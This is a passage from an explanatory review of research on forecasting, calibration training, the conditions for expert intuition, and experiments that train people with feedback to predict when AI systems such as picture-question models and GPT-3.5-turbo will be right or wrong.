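The superforecasters in the table were the top 2% from the first year. Mellers and colleagues placed these 60 people in five elite teams for the second year. Aldous's simulation showed that luck can put mediocre forecasters at the top of a leaderboard, but people who won by luck should fall back the following year. The superforecasters did not, so much of their success must have come from skill.

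The cause of their lead is less clear. They had already proved themselves, they worked with other strong forecasters and they had a flattering title. They also put in far more effort, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Mellers and colleagues believe that working together helped the elite forecasters learn faster. But the researchers put all the top performers into elite teams, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the teams from the ability of the people in them.

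The evidence on practice is also mixed. People who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate in most years. They may have learned from the extra effort, but they may also have been more interested in the questions or have seen more recent news. Scores also improved during each year, but forecasting gets easier as a question approaches its closing date.

A better test is to compare returning forecasters with newcomers on the same new questions. The project's researchers found that a previous year's experience did not significantly improve scores. This is discouraging for practice with feedback, because returning forecasters had already seen the outcomes of dozens of questions and their own Brier scores. World politics may be unusually hard to learn this way, since each question takes about three months to resolve and the next may concern a different country.

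Participants needed a university degree to enter, and almost two thirds had postgraduate training. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of them and more than 150,000 forecasts, reports that they had above-average intelligence and political knowledge. Among participants in the later years, those with higher cognitive ability did not gain significantly more from training. But the project can't show whether a 45-minute lesson would help people with much less education.

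The forecasters also had little overconfidence for training to reduce. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) put it at about 3%, and at 1% among people who had both training and a team. Overconfidence was worst in forecasts made with complete certainty. Mellers and colleagues found that when people gave a forecast of 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time.

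### A commercial course for intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial calibration course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, whose work includes judging how likely events are. The online course takes three to four hours and combines explanations, repeated quizzes and feedback on both answers and calibration. Before and after the course, the analysts answered questions about city populations. For some questions, they judged a statement true or false and said how confident they were. For the rest, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the right number.

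The course gives special attention to ranges, because most people make them too narrow. It asks participants to imagine choosing between two bets on the same prize, one that pays if the answer falls inside their range and a game of luck with a 90% chance of winning. Anyone who prefers the game is less than 90% confident in their range and should widen it. The course also tells participants to start with extremely wide ranges and then narrow them.

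The analysts' ranges were too narrow before the course and better calibrated afterwards. But on the true-or-false questions, they were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. If an analyst is 70% confident but right 75% of the time, becoming more cautious makes the error larger.

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident but no better at sensing when they were right. The study had no untrained comparison group, so taking a second test could account for some of the change. Most analysts also took that test within five days of finishing the course. But if the course had taught a general ability to judge their own knowledge, analysts who improved more on one kind of question should have tended to improve more on the other. They did not, which fits Kelly and Mandel's interpretation.

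## When experience makes people better judges

The Canadian analysts did not learn from their course how to tell right answers from wrong ones. Doing so requires knowing which details of a case matter. People in some professions evidently learn this over years of work, while those in others don't, even after working just as long.

### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to explain why some experienced people judge well and others don't. They had expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and acted on it successfully. Kahneman had studied professionals whose confident judgements were wrong. Kahneman himself had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure how each would do, and stayed sure even after results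 from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

The two agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, and the expert recalls the answer. This can work only under two conditions. First, the environment must contain valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. Second, the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

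A burning building probably shows some signs before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has had many chances to learn them. A stockbroker also gets years of practice but can learn little from it, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. Kahneman and Klein group long-range political forecasting with stock picking, because experts in a study by Philip Tetlock did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. The Good Judgment Project's best forecasters did well a few months ahead, so the difficulty seems to come from the long time span rather than from politics itself.

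A cue can be valid even if it doesn't always predict the outcome. In bridge and poker, a good decision often loses, but it wins more often than a bad one, and players can learn to tell good decisions from bad ones.

People can also learn cues without being able to name them. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and used their answers to list the signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then based a training programme for new nurses on the list. Kahneman and Klein report that the programme spread widely, but do not say whether it helped nurses detect more infections.

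Kahneman and Klein write that skill will eventually develop in talented people if both conditions hold. One of their own examples suggests that the two conditions may not be enough, though they look necessary. Baseball scouts had plenty of chances to learn which players succeed, yet they gave too much weight to a player's appearance and too little to things that mattered more.

Researchers also don't always identify experts by their performance. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler count people as experts only if they repeatedly perform better than others. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that studies of people like fire commanders mostly rely on the opinion of colleagues. The evidence that these commanders have good intuition is therefore weaker than the evidence for chess masters, whose ratings come from games won and lost.

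### Which occupations show skill

Psychologists disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, points out that decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers had mostly studied experts in fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same.

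Shanteau found evidence of skill in several occupations, including livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The skilled groups tended to have predictable outcomes, good feedback and material that does not change while they judge it. For example, a grain inspector can grade the same sample twice and compare the results, but an admissions officer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done.

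Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists because they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. An auditor may judge unpaid invoices well but miss signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than hail. A person's profession is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular judgement is sound. Their confidence is also a poor guide, because it can carry over from tasks they have mastered to ones they haven't.

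The contrast between occupations may look larger than it is because researchers judge experts by different standards. Researchers who admire experts usually compare them with their peers, while sceptics compare them with a statistical formula. A clinician who predicts better than a beginner but worse than a formula would count as skilled by the first standard but not by the second.

### Kind and wicked environments

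Feedback can be quick and clear but still misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, from wicked ones, where it is missing or biased. *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes Hogarth's example of a kind environment, the work of a meteorologist, who knows how weather systems develop, has plenty of current data and soon finds out whether a forecast was right.

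Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's example of a wicked environment. A physician in the early twentieth century often sensed that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. The predictions came true because the physician did not wash between patients and was spreading the disease by hand. These forecasts would have had an excellent Brier score, and more practice would have made the physician more confident. Someone could have discovered the mistake only by leaving some of the suspected patients untouched and seeing that they stayed well.

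### Learning from several uncertain cues

In the laboratory, psychologists can decide how well the cues predict the outcome and what feedback people get. In a typical experiment, a participant sees a student's earlier grades, coursework marks and number of absences, and predicts the student's exam mark. The experimenter may then reveal the real mark. After enough students, the experimenter can calculate how much weight each cue should have had and how much the participant gave it.

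This approach comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which treats the cues as a lens through which a person sees an outcome that is not directly visible. The calculation fits two weighted sums to the same cues:

exam mark = weighted sum of the cues + remainder
prediction = another weighted sum of the cues + another remainder

The method of fitting ensures that neither remainder correlates with any of the cues. Predictions and marks can therefore agree for only two reasons: the sums are alike, or the remainders are. The lens model equation adds up these two parts, as Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, explain:

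rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

All the terms are correlations:

- rₐ, achievement, is the correlation between the person's predictions and the outcomes.
- Rₑ, environmental predictability, is how closely the outcomes follow the best weighted sum of the cues.
- Rₛ, consistency, is how closely the person's predictions follow the weighted sum that describes them best. Someone who gives different answers to identical cases has low consistency.
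- G, matching, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the person weights the cues in the right proportions.
- C is the correlation between the two remainders. It is above zero if the person picks up something that the sums leave out, such as an extra cue, or the fact that absences harm only weak students.

Suppose predictability is 0.9, consistency is 0.8, matching is 0.7 and C is zero. Achievement is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50, so a person can do moderately well on every component and still make mediocre predictions. Raising C to 0.2 would add only 0.05.

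Different kinds of training affect different terms. The last column of the table shows what achievement would be if one term rose to 1 and the others stayed the same.

| Term | What could raise it | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, now 0.7 | Learning how strongly each cue relates to the outcome | 0.72 |
| Consistency, now 0.8 | Practice, or following a written rule every time | 0.63 |
| Predictability, now 0.9 | Finding better cues | 0.56 |
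| C, now 0 | Learning exceptions and cues that the sums miss | 0.77 |

Practice with the same cues can't raise predictability, because predictability is a property of the task. People can raise it by looking for new information, as the Good Judgment Project's forecasters did when they looked up how often similar events had happened. Training in stating probabilities may not affect achievement, because achievement is a correlation, which isn't affected by whether the numbers are too high or too low overall. Ben's forecasts about the business plans were far too low, but they had an achievement of 1.

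Inconsistency makes people worse judges. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians used personality test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher, Lewis Goldberg, worked out a formula that imitated how each clinician weighted the scores, then tested both the clinicians and the formulas on new cases. The formulas almost always beat the clinicians they imitated, because each formula applied its clinician's faulty weights the same way every time.

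### What decades of experiments found

Karelaia and Hogarth combined lens model results from 259 tasks in 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgements. On average, achievement was 0.55, predictability 0.79, consistency 0.80 and matching 0.81. Replacing people with formulas that used those people's own weights would have raised average achievement to about 0.64. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks, so its figures may differ slightly from these.

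Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. Predictability had almost no correlation with matching (−0.01), so people weighted the cues about as well in noisy tasks as in orderly ones. This is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's first condition, because noise still limits how accurate predictions can be, and with an average predictability of 0.79, few of these tasks can have been as unpredictable as share prices.

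Professional experience can apparently make people more predictable without making them more accurate. Once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between tasks, experts weighted the evidence more consistently than novices did, but their weights were no closer to the right ones.

### Why outcomes alone often fail

Suppose a participant predicts a mark of 75 for a student with excellent earlier grades and many absences, and the student gets 60. The participant can see the size of the error but not its cause. They may have given too much weight to the grades or too little to the absences, or the student may have been ill on the day. If they decide to give absences more weight, and the next student also has many absences but gets 80, they would naturally reduce that weight again. Someone who changes their weights after every result will become less consistent and may get no closer to the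 right weights, which would explain why outcome feedback sometimes makes people worse at predicting.

In 1980 the Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer concluded that learning from trial and error in such tasks is slow and difficult (described in Callahan, 1990, *The Effects of Feedback, Forecast, and Standard Error Information on Policy Decisions*). He blamed the learners rather than the feedback, arguing that people lack the mental tools for dealing with chance. An alternative explanation is that people can't tell from an outcome which weight to change. This explanation is favoured by the finding that people learn faster from outcomes when the cues are several advisers' own estimates of the answer, so that each outcome shows directly which adviser came closest.

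If the second explanation is right, people should do better when someone tells them how the cues relate to the outcome, for example that earlier grades matter twice as much as absences. Researchers call this task information. Studies had often combined it with information about how learners use the cues and about how well their judgements fit the task. A 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor separated the three and found that people learned more from task information than from information about their own judgements. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992) then compared the components experimentally. A follow-up, *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (Balzer, Hammer and colleagues), reported that task information was the necessary one. Task information resembles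 the environmental feedback that helped people tell cases apart in Stone and Opel's study.

Karelaia and Hogarth also conclude that task information is the most effective kind of feedback. To measure learning, they multiplied matching by consistency, which leaves out how predictable the task was, and compared the result in the first and last blocks of trials. People had about 100 trials to learn from, on average.

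| Feedback | Tasks | Score at the start | Gain | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Outcomes | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| How the learner uses the cues | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| How the cues relate to outcomes | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Some tasks offered more than one kind of feedback and count in more than one row. People with task information gained the most, but they started lowest and finished no higher than the others. Their tasks may have been harder, or they may have had more room to improve. After adjusting for the starting score and other differences, Karelaia and Hogarth estimate that task information added about 0.1 to the final score. Feedback about outcomes or about the learner's own judgements made no detectable difference. When they repeated the analysis with achievement, which measures how accurate the predictions are, no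 kind of feedback had a reliable effect.

The meta-analysis therefore supports task information less strongly than its conclusion suggests. The experiments by Balzer and colleagues are better evidence because they compared different kinds of feedback directly.

The first row of the table shows, surprisingly, that people without feedback improved more than people who saw outcomes. With only ten tasks, this could easily be an accident of which studies left feedback out. But a US defence report, *The Effects of Feedback and Predictability of Human Judgment*, found something similar within one experiment. When all the groups had equal information about the task, a group without feedback did at least as well as the groups with feedback.

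### When outcomes are enough

People can still learn from results. Kahneman and Klein argue that people will find simple, valid cues if they get enough experience and rapid feedback, unless the feedback is misleading. Karelaia and Hogarth review earlier research that supports this claim. It found that outcomes helped people in simple tasks, such as those with two cues.

The weaker a cue is, the more cases a learner needs to see. Suppose a learner sees ten cases, five with a cue and five without it. If the event happens 90% of the time with the cue and 10% of the time without it, there is a more than 99% chance that the learner will see the event more often with the cue. If the rates are 55% and 45%, that chance falls to half, and there is about a one-in-four chance of seeing the opposite pattern, with a tie in the remaining cases. Even with 100 cases, the learner will fail to see the correct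 pattern nearly one time in five, and few people could keep an accurate tally of 100 cases in their heads, let alone for several cues at once.

People may also be able to learn from outcomes alone when they only have to choose between rules they already know. In *The importance of learning when making inferences*, Rieskamp proposes that people have several strategies, such as relying on the best cue or adding up all the cues, and come to favour those that have worked. In one experiment that Rieskamp reanalysed, participants did not know at first which strategy would succeed, and learned this from experience. Choosing between two strategies takes much less evidence than estimating a separate weight for each of five cues.

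People can struggle to learn a perfectly predictable task from outcomes if they don't know what to look for. Adelman (1981) varied whether a task's subject matter hinted at how the cues worked. When it didn't, people did better with cognitive feedback, which includes information about the cues and about their own judgements, than with outcomes, even though the cues completely determined the answer. A participant who sees the label "absences" can guess that more of them means a lower mark, but one who sees "cue B" first has to discover whether it raises or lowers the mark.

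Anyone who can tell people how cues relate to outcomes could instead put the right weights into a formula and leave out the person. In the worked example, a person who learned the weights perfectly would reach an achievement of 0.72, while the formula would reach 0.9. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas predicted better than people in 63 of the studies, people predicted better in eight, and the other 65 found no difference.

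But a formula needs a complete enough list of cues, a measurable outcome, a large set of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Many judgements do not meet these requirements. Experts can also notice that a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern, which a formula will miss if the unusual feature isn't one of its cues. Kahneman and Klein therefore want people to keep supervising formulas, though they warn that supervisors tend to become passive and less vigilant once a formula is used to make the decisions.

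## Experiments that trained people with feedback on an AI system

An AI system ought to be easier to learn to predict than a share price or a job applicant, because it can answer thousands of questions in an hour and a computer can immediately mark predictions of short answers. But very few researchers have asked people to predict an AI system's behaviour, shown them what it did and then tested whether their predictions improved. The most direct experiment is almost ten years old.

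### Fifty pictures with instant feedback

In 2017, Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied a system that answered questions about pictures. It was among the best of its kind but got only 62% of questions right. Many of its mistakes followed a pattern. For example, it had no mechanism for counting objects, and about half the time it settled on an answer after processing only half the question. People who had never seen it at work expected it to get 75% of questions right, and often expected it to count correctly.

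To find out whether practice would help, the researchers gave each participant one question, such as "Is it raining?" or "How many people are there?", about 100 different pictures. Some participants predicted whether the system would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. For the first 50 pictures, half of the participants in each task made each prediction and then saw what the system had done. They also saw a running score and could scroll back through earlier pictures. The other half saw the same number of pictures without feedback. Nobody got feedback on the last 50 pictures, which were the test.

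| Group or strategy | Failure prediction | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |
| Always predicting the most common outcome | 58.3% | 13.4% |
| Always predicting the system's usual answer to that question | does not apply | 31.4% |

Feedback improved failure prediction by 13 percentage points and output prediction by 30, but the sample was small. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report 28 people in this comparison, but they also write that two people took each of the seven questions in each of the four groups, which makes 56. Only 56 fits their total of 415 participants across all their experiments, so each average for people in the table probably comes from 14 participants. The gain in output prediction is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the gain in failure prediction is less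 certain.

### What people learned from the pictures

Part of the gain in output prediction could have come without looking at the pictures. People without feedback did not know what kind of answer to expect. For example, the system answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than clock times, and it usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" A participant who learned only the usual answer to their question would have scored 31.4% on average. People with feedback scored almost 20 points higher, so they must have learned to connect features of the pictures with particular answers.

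The output test was also unusual. The researchers paired the questions with random pictures, and cite an estimate that about 79% of such pairs make no sense. Participants were therefore mostly predicting how the system would answer questions that didn't fit the picture, such as what colour an umbrella was when there was no umbrella. These questions clearly reveal a system's tendencies, but users seldom ask them.

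For failure prediction, the researchers used only questions that fitted the pictures. It is harder to tell what people learned here, because the paper does not report the score someone would get by learning only how often the system answered their question correctly. Suppose the system answers the question about animals correctly 85% of the time and the question about counting 30% of the time. Someone who always predicts success on the animal question will be right 85% of the time, and someone who always predicts failure on the counting question will be right 70% of the time, though neither has learned to tell an easy picture from a hard one. Some or all of the 13 points could have come from this kind of learning.

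Participants' comments suggest that they looked for finer patterns but were unsure of them. One thought the system named the brightest colour in the picture. Another guessed that it recognised animals when their faces were visible, "but I'm really not sure".

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained computer programs to predict the system's failures, using about 81,000 examples. A simple cut-off on the system's confidence in its answer was right 60% of the time. A neural network that received the question and the picture was right 65% of the time, and one that received the system's confidence in all 1,000 possible answers reached 81%. People given feedback reached 75.8% after only 50 examples. The comparison favours the people, because each person practised on one question while the programs learned from many different ones. The researchers decline to draw conclusions about the relative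 abilities of people and machines.

### Choosing what to show a learner

People who practiced on groups of pictures did better during training than people who saw one picture at a time, but worse on the test. In this version of the output task, learners saw 4 to 16 pictures for which the system had given the same answer, and had to guess that answer. They were right 68.7% of the time during training, compared with 49.3% for people who saw single pictures. On the test, which used single pictures for everyone, they scored 41.6%, compared with 51.1% for the other group. Chandrasekaran and colleagues think that looking for what a group of pictures had in common distracted people from the details of each one.

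Showing people information about the system's internal workings did not help either. Some participants saw bars for the system's confidence in its five most likely answers, but not the answers themselves. Others saw one of two kinds of map highlighting the parts of the picture that had influenced the answer. All of them also got feedback, but none of these groups did significantly better than people who got feedback alone. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they had found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in this extra information. But each group had about 14 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

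The confidence bars may have failed for the simpler reason that the height of the top bar was almost useless for predicting whether the system would be right. The best cut-off on the system's confidence in its top answer predicted its failures with 60% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for always predicting success.

Robotics researchers have tried choosing examples to suit the individual learner. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a common method, in which people watch demonstrations of a robot's behaviour and then mark the path they expect it to take in a new setting. If they are wrong, they see the correct path next to their own. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) used people's test answers to estimate their current beliefs, and picked the next demonstrations accordingly. This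 reduced regret, a measure of how far people's answers fell short of the best path, by 43% compared with a baseline method. But these robots always take the best path towards a fixed goal, so a learner who works out the goal can predict the path, whereas a chatbot's behaviour does not follow from a single goal in this way.

### Judging an AI by its stated confidence

People learn to use an AI's confidence when it is a good guide to whether the AI is right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people one-second animations of moving coloured dots. After each one, an AI named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was correct, found out immediately and earned one cent for each correct judgement.

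Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of a simulated AI for 50 trials. The dots didn't help participants, because there were equal numbers of each colour. The AI was "correct" in half of the trials, so participants could beat guessing only by learning how its confidence related to its accuracy.

| Version of the AI | Typical confidence when correct | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
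|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

In a session that typically lasted nine minutes, participants improved by 24 to 32 points. They learned to tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones, rather than just trusting it more or less overall. In the overconfident condition, people at first accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers, but by the end they accepted only 19% of them, along with 92% of the correct ones. There was no comparison group without feedback, but people who never learned whether the AI's answers were correct could hardly have discovered that it was overconfident.

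The task was much easier than predicting a real system because it had a single, extremely informative cue. Given how Li and Steyvers generated the confidence levels, the standard AI was correct about 96% of the time when it reported 60% confidence and 4% when it reported 40%. A perfect judge would have been right in 97% of trials. The simulated AI's confidence would score above 0.99 out of 1 for discrimination, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the real language models in the exam study by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues.

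Participants also never stated a probability. Li and Steyvers report that calibration improved, but they measured it by comparing how often the AI was correct at each confidence level with how often participants judged it correct. This works when the AI is either nearly always correct or nearly always wrong at almost every confidence level. If an AI were correct 70% of the time at some confidence level, the best strategy would be to judge it correct every time, but the measure would count this as a 30-point error. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people can learn to say "70%" when 70% is right.

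### A rule for learning from each result

Li and Steyvers propose a formula for how people turn the AI's stated confidence into their own belief that it is correct:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the confidence the AI reports, and v is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is correct. Both are in log odds, which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The intercept, b, is baseline trust, meaning how far the person believes the AI when it reports 50% confidence. The slope, w, is sensitivity, meaning how much the person's belief changes with the AI's confidence. If b is 0 and w is 1, the person takes the AI's confidence at face value.

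After each trial, the person compares their estimate with the result, g, which is 1 if the AI was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and changes both numbers:

error = g − v
new b = b + α × error
new w = w + α × error × ln(c / (1 − c))

The learning rate, α, sets the size of the change. This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain how animals learn from rewards and punishments. Surprising results cause larger changes than expected ones.

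Li and Steyvers estimate that people started with an average trust of 0.60 and an average sensitivity of 0.69. Suppose such a person sees the AI give an answer with 90% confidence. The log odds of 90% are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so the log odds of the person's belief are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which is a probability of 0.89. The answer turns out to be wrong, so the error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.18:

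new b = 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.89 = 0.44
new w = 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.34

The next time the AI reports 90% confidence, the person's log odds that it is correct are 0.44 + 0.34 × 2.20 = 1.18, or a probability of about 0.76.

The mistake also changes what the person believes at other confidence levels. The third column of the table shows the effect of the 0.18 rate. The last column uses the rates Li and Steyvers estimated for wrong answers in the overconfident condition, 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity.

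| Confidence the AI reports | Belief before the mistake | After it, with one rate of 0.18 | After it, with the overconfident condition's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 76% | 82% |
| 50% | 65% | 61% | 55% |
| 10% | 29% | 43% | 25% |

With a single learning rate, one confident mistake makes the person trust the AI more when it reports 10% confidence, because their lower sensitivity means they have started to treat all its confidence levels as less meaningful. This moves their trust in the right direction if the AI's confidence is reversed, but not if the AI is only overconfident, since a low number is then still a strong warning. With the other rates, the person becomes more sceptical at every confidence level, which suits an overconfident AI.

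Li and Steyvers conclude that people give more weight to the results that reveal most about the AI. This may give participants too much credit, because they did not know at the start which version they had and so could not have chosen the right learning rates from the first trial. The differences between conditions may partly reflect how a simple formula fits four different sets of data. Still, the formula agreed with participants' decisions in 75% of trials.

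### When high confidence meant error

In the reversed condition, the AI was usually correct when its confidence was low and wrong when it was high. Participants started below chance, at 42%, because they believed the AI when it sounded sure. On average, they then improved by as many points as people in the other conditions, but they split into two very different groups. In the last 20 trials, 44% of them were right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% of participants in each of the other conditions. Some of those who scored above 60% may have been lucky, since someone guessing has about a 13% chance of getting more than 12 out of 20 right.

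The people who learned and those who failed to learn both started with the usual belief that higher confidence means higher accuracy. By the end, those who failed to learn had an average sensitivity of almost exactly zero, which suggests that many of them had stopped using the AI's confidence as a guide. Those who learned had an average sensitivity of −2.15, meaning that on average they treated higher confidence as a sign of lower accuracy.

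According to the model, successful learners changed their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as the others after the AI was wrong, and about three times as fast after it was correct. This difference doesn't explain why they succeeded, because Li and Steyvers sorted people by how well they did at the end, and people who end up with a reversed rule must have changed their sensitivity more. The experiment can't show whether the others weren't paying attention, never thought that the scale might be reversed, or needed more trials.

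Telling participants in one sentence that high confidence meant error might have helped more of them than showing them 50 results did. Li and Steyvers did not test this, but such a benefit would fit the older research, in which people learned better when told how cues relate to outcomes than when shown only the outcomes.

### Learning how often an AI is right

When nothing about a case indicates whether an AI will fail, people can learn only its overall accuracy. In the multi-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the researchers placed the scripted AI's errors at random, so participants had no such clues. The AI was correct on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. Participants saw the right answer after each of ten trials per task, yet on average their estimates moved only about half as far as Bayes' rule required.

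The same researchers later found that this average was misleading because it combined trials in which people changed their estimate with trials in which they did not (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026, *The Belief Update Gate*). Participants kept the same estimate in 67% of trials. When they did change it, they moved it about 95% as far as Bayes' rule required. They were more likely to change it after a surprising result.

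Leaving out the trials with no change was bound to raise the average, so the 95% does not show that people reason almost perfectly whenever they pay attention. The researchers themselves warn against reading it as a measure of how people learn. People who leave their estimate unchanged may still be learning. Suppose someone is 80% confident in the AI, as if they had already seen eight successes in ten. One more success should raise their confidence only to 82%, and many people would not bother to move a slider by two points. A failure should lower it to 73%, which is harder to ignore. A trainer therefore can't tell from an unchanged number alone whether a learner is ignoring the results or rounding.

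How much people learn from a record also depends on who they think produced it. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) showed 900 people the same sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Some participants believed that the outcomes were an AI's stock-market predictions, others that they were a person's, and others that they came from dice. A record with more successes raised expectations most for the person, less for the AI and least for the dice. Participants got feedback only after they had made all these judgements, so the study did not test whether practice would change how they read a record.

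### Practice with a language model

The experiments so far used an old picture system or a simulated AI. Jones and colleagues used a chatbot and found that feedback made people's reliance on it depend on how accurate the chatbot had been, but they did not ask people for predictions. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether people can practise predicting a real language model's failures.

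The experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model by then, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test covering dozens of school and university subjects. Twenty people recorded whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, or were uncertain. They then read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, such as its tendency to fail on questions involving calculation, and practised on further questions with feedback. Finally, they judged the original 20 questions again, without feedback.

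Eighteen of the 20 participants did better the second time. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. People without graduate-level training in computer science improved by an average of 20 percentage points, and those with it by 11. An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues taught people the same descriptions and found no benefit, but it measured how many questions people got right with the AI's help. Stringham and colleagues argue that this was the wrong measure, because a person can correctly decide not to trust the model and still not know the answer.

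Their own measure has a different weakness, because they scored participants on whether their judgements followed from the descriptions, not on whether they correctly predicted which questions GPT-3.5-turbo would get right. If the description says that the model fails at calculation, a participant who correctly predicts that it will get an easy sum right loses a mark. The test therefore shows that people could remember and apply what they had just read, but it shows that they could predict the model only as far as the descriptions were accurate.

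Some of the improvement may also come from learning how the test worked. The researchers added five questions that matched none of the descriptions, and the right response to these was apparently "uncertain". Participants scored zero on them before the lesson and 63% afterwards. If these five were among the 20 questions, they alone would have raised the average score by about 16 points, roughly the size of the whole improvement.

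Results for individual subjects were very uneven:

| Subject | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions mentioned nine of the ten subjects on which participants improved, but none of the four on which they got worse. People seem to have applied the descriptions too broadly. After reading that the model did well on sociology questions, they expected it to do well on moral scenarios too. After reading that it was bad at calculation, they expected it to fail on machine learning questions. A broad rule about where a model fails can therefore worsen predictions about related subjects unless learners also practise recognising where the rule doesn't apply.

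It is uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary users. Stringham and colleagues first tried recruiting participants online, but in a pilot with six people, they trusted only two to have understood the task, even after rewriting the instructions. They then recruited people they knew, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The study also had no group that took the test twice without the lesson, so it can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of seeing the questions again.

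A lesson or a practice session can help only if a model's mistakes are concentrated in recognisable places. Stringham and colleagues measure this with two numbers for each kind of question:

coverage = the model's wrong answers on this kind of question / all its wrong answers
error ratio = its wrong answers on this kind of question / its right answers on this kind of question

The researchers consider a pattern worth teaching if the error ratio is at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three. In a set of school mathematics problems, five kinds of problem met this standard for GPT-3.5-turbo and together covered 38% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one kind did, covering 11%. The researchers left out one other kind, on which accuracy was zero. Most of GPT-4o's errors were therefore on kinds of problem it usually got right. A learner who sees 50 of its answers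 would see few mistakes, and these might have little in common.

### Retention and transfer

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people practised predicting a current language model or AI agent, got feedback after each prediction, and then took a test days or weeks later, on a different kind of task or on a different model. Such a test matters because companies replace their models often and people use the same chatbot for many purposes. Li and Steyvers say their experiment did not explore forgetting or transfer. Stringham and colleagues tested all participants within 75 minutes, on questions the participants had already seen.

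Chandrasekaran and colleagues remark that, in informal studies, people's ability to predict one picture system carried over to another, but they give no figures. This is the only evidence from these experiments on transfer between models. If the two systems learned from the same pictures and questions, they may have shared many habits, such as answering "no" when asked whether it is raining.

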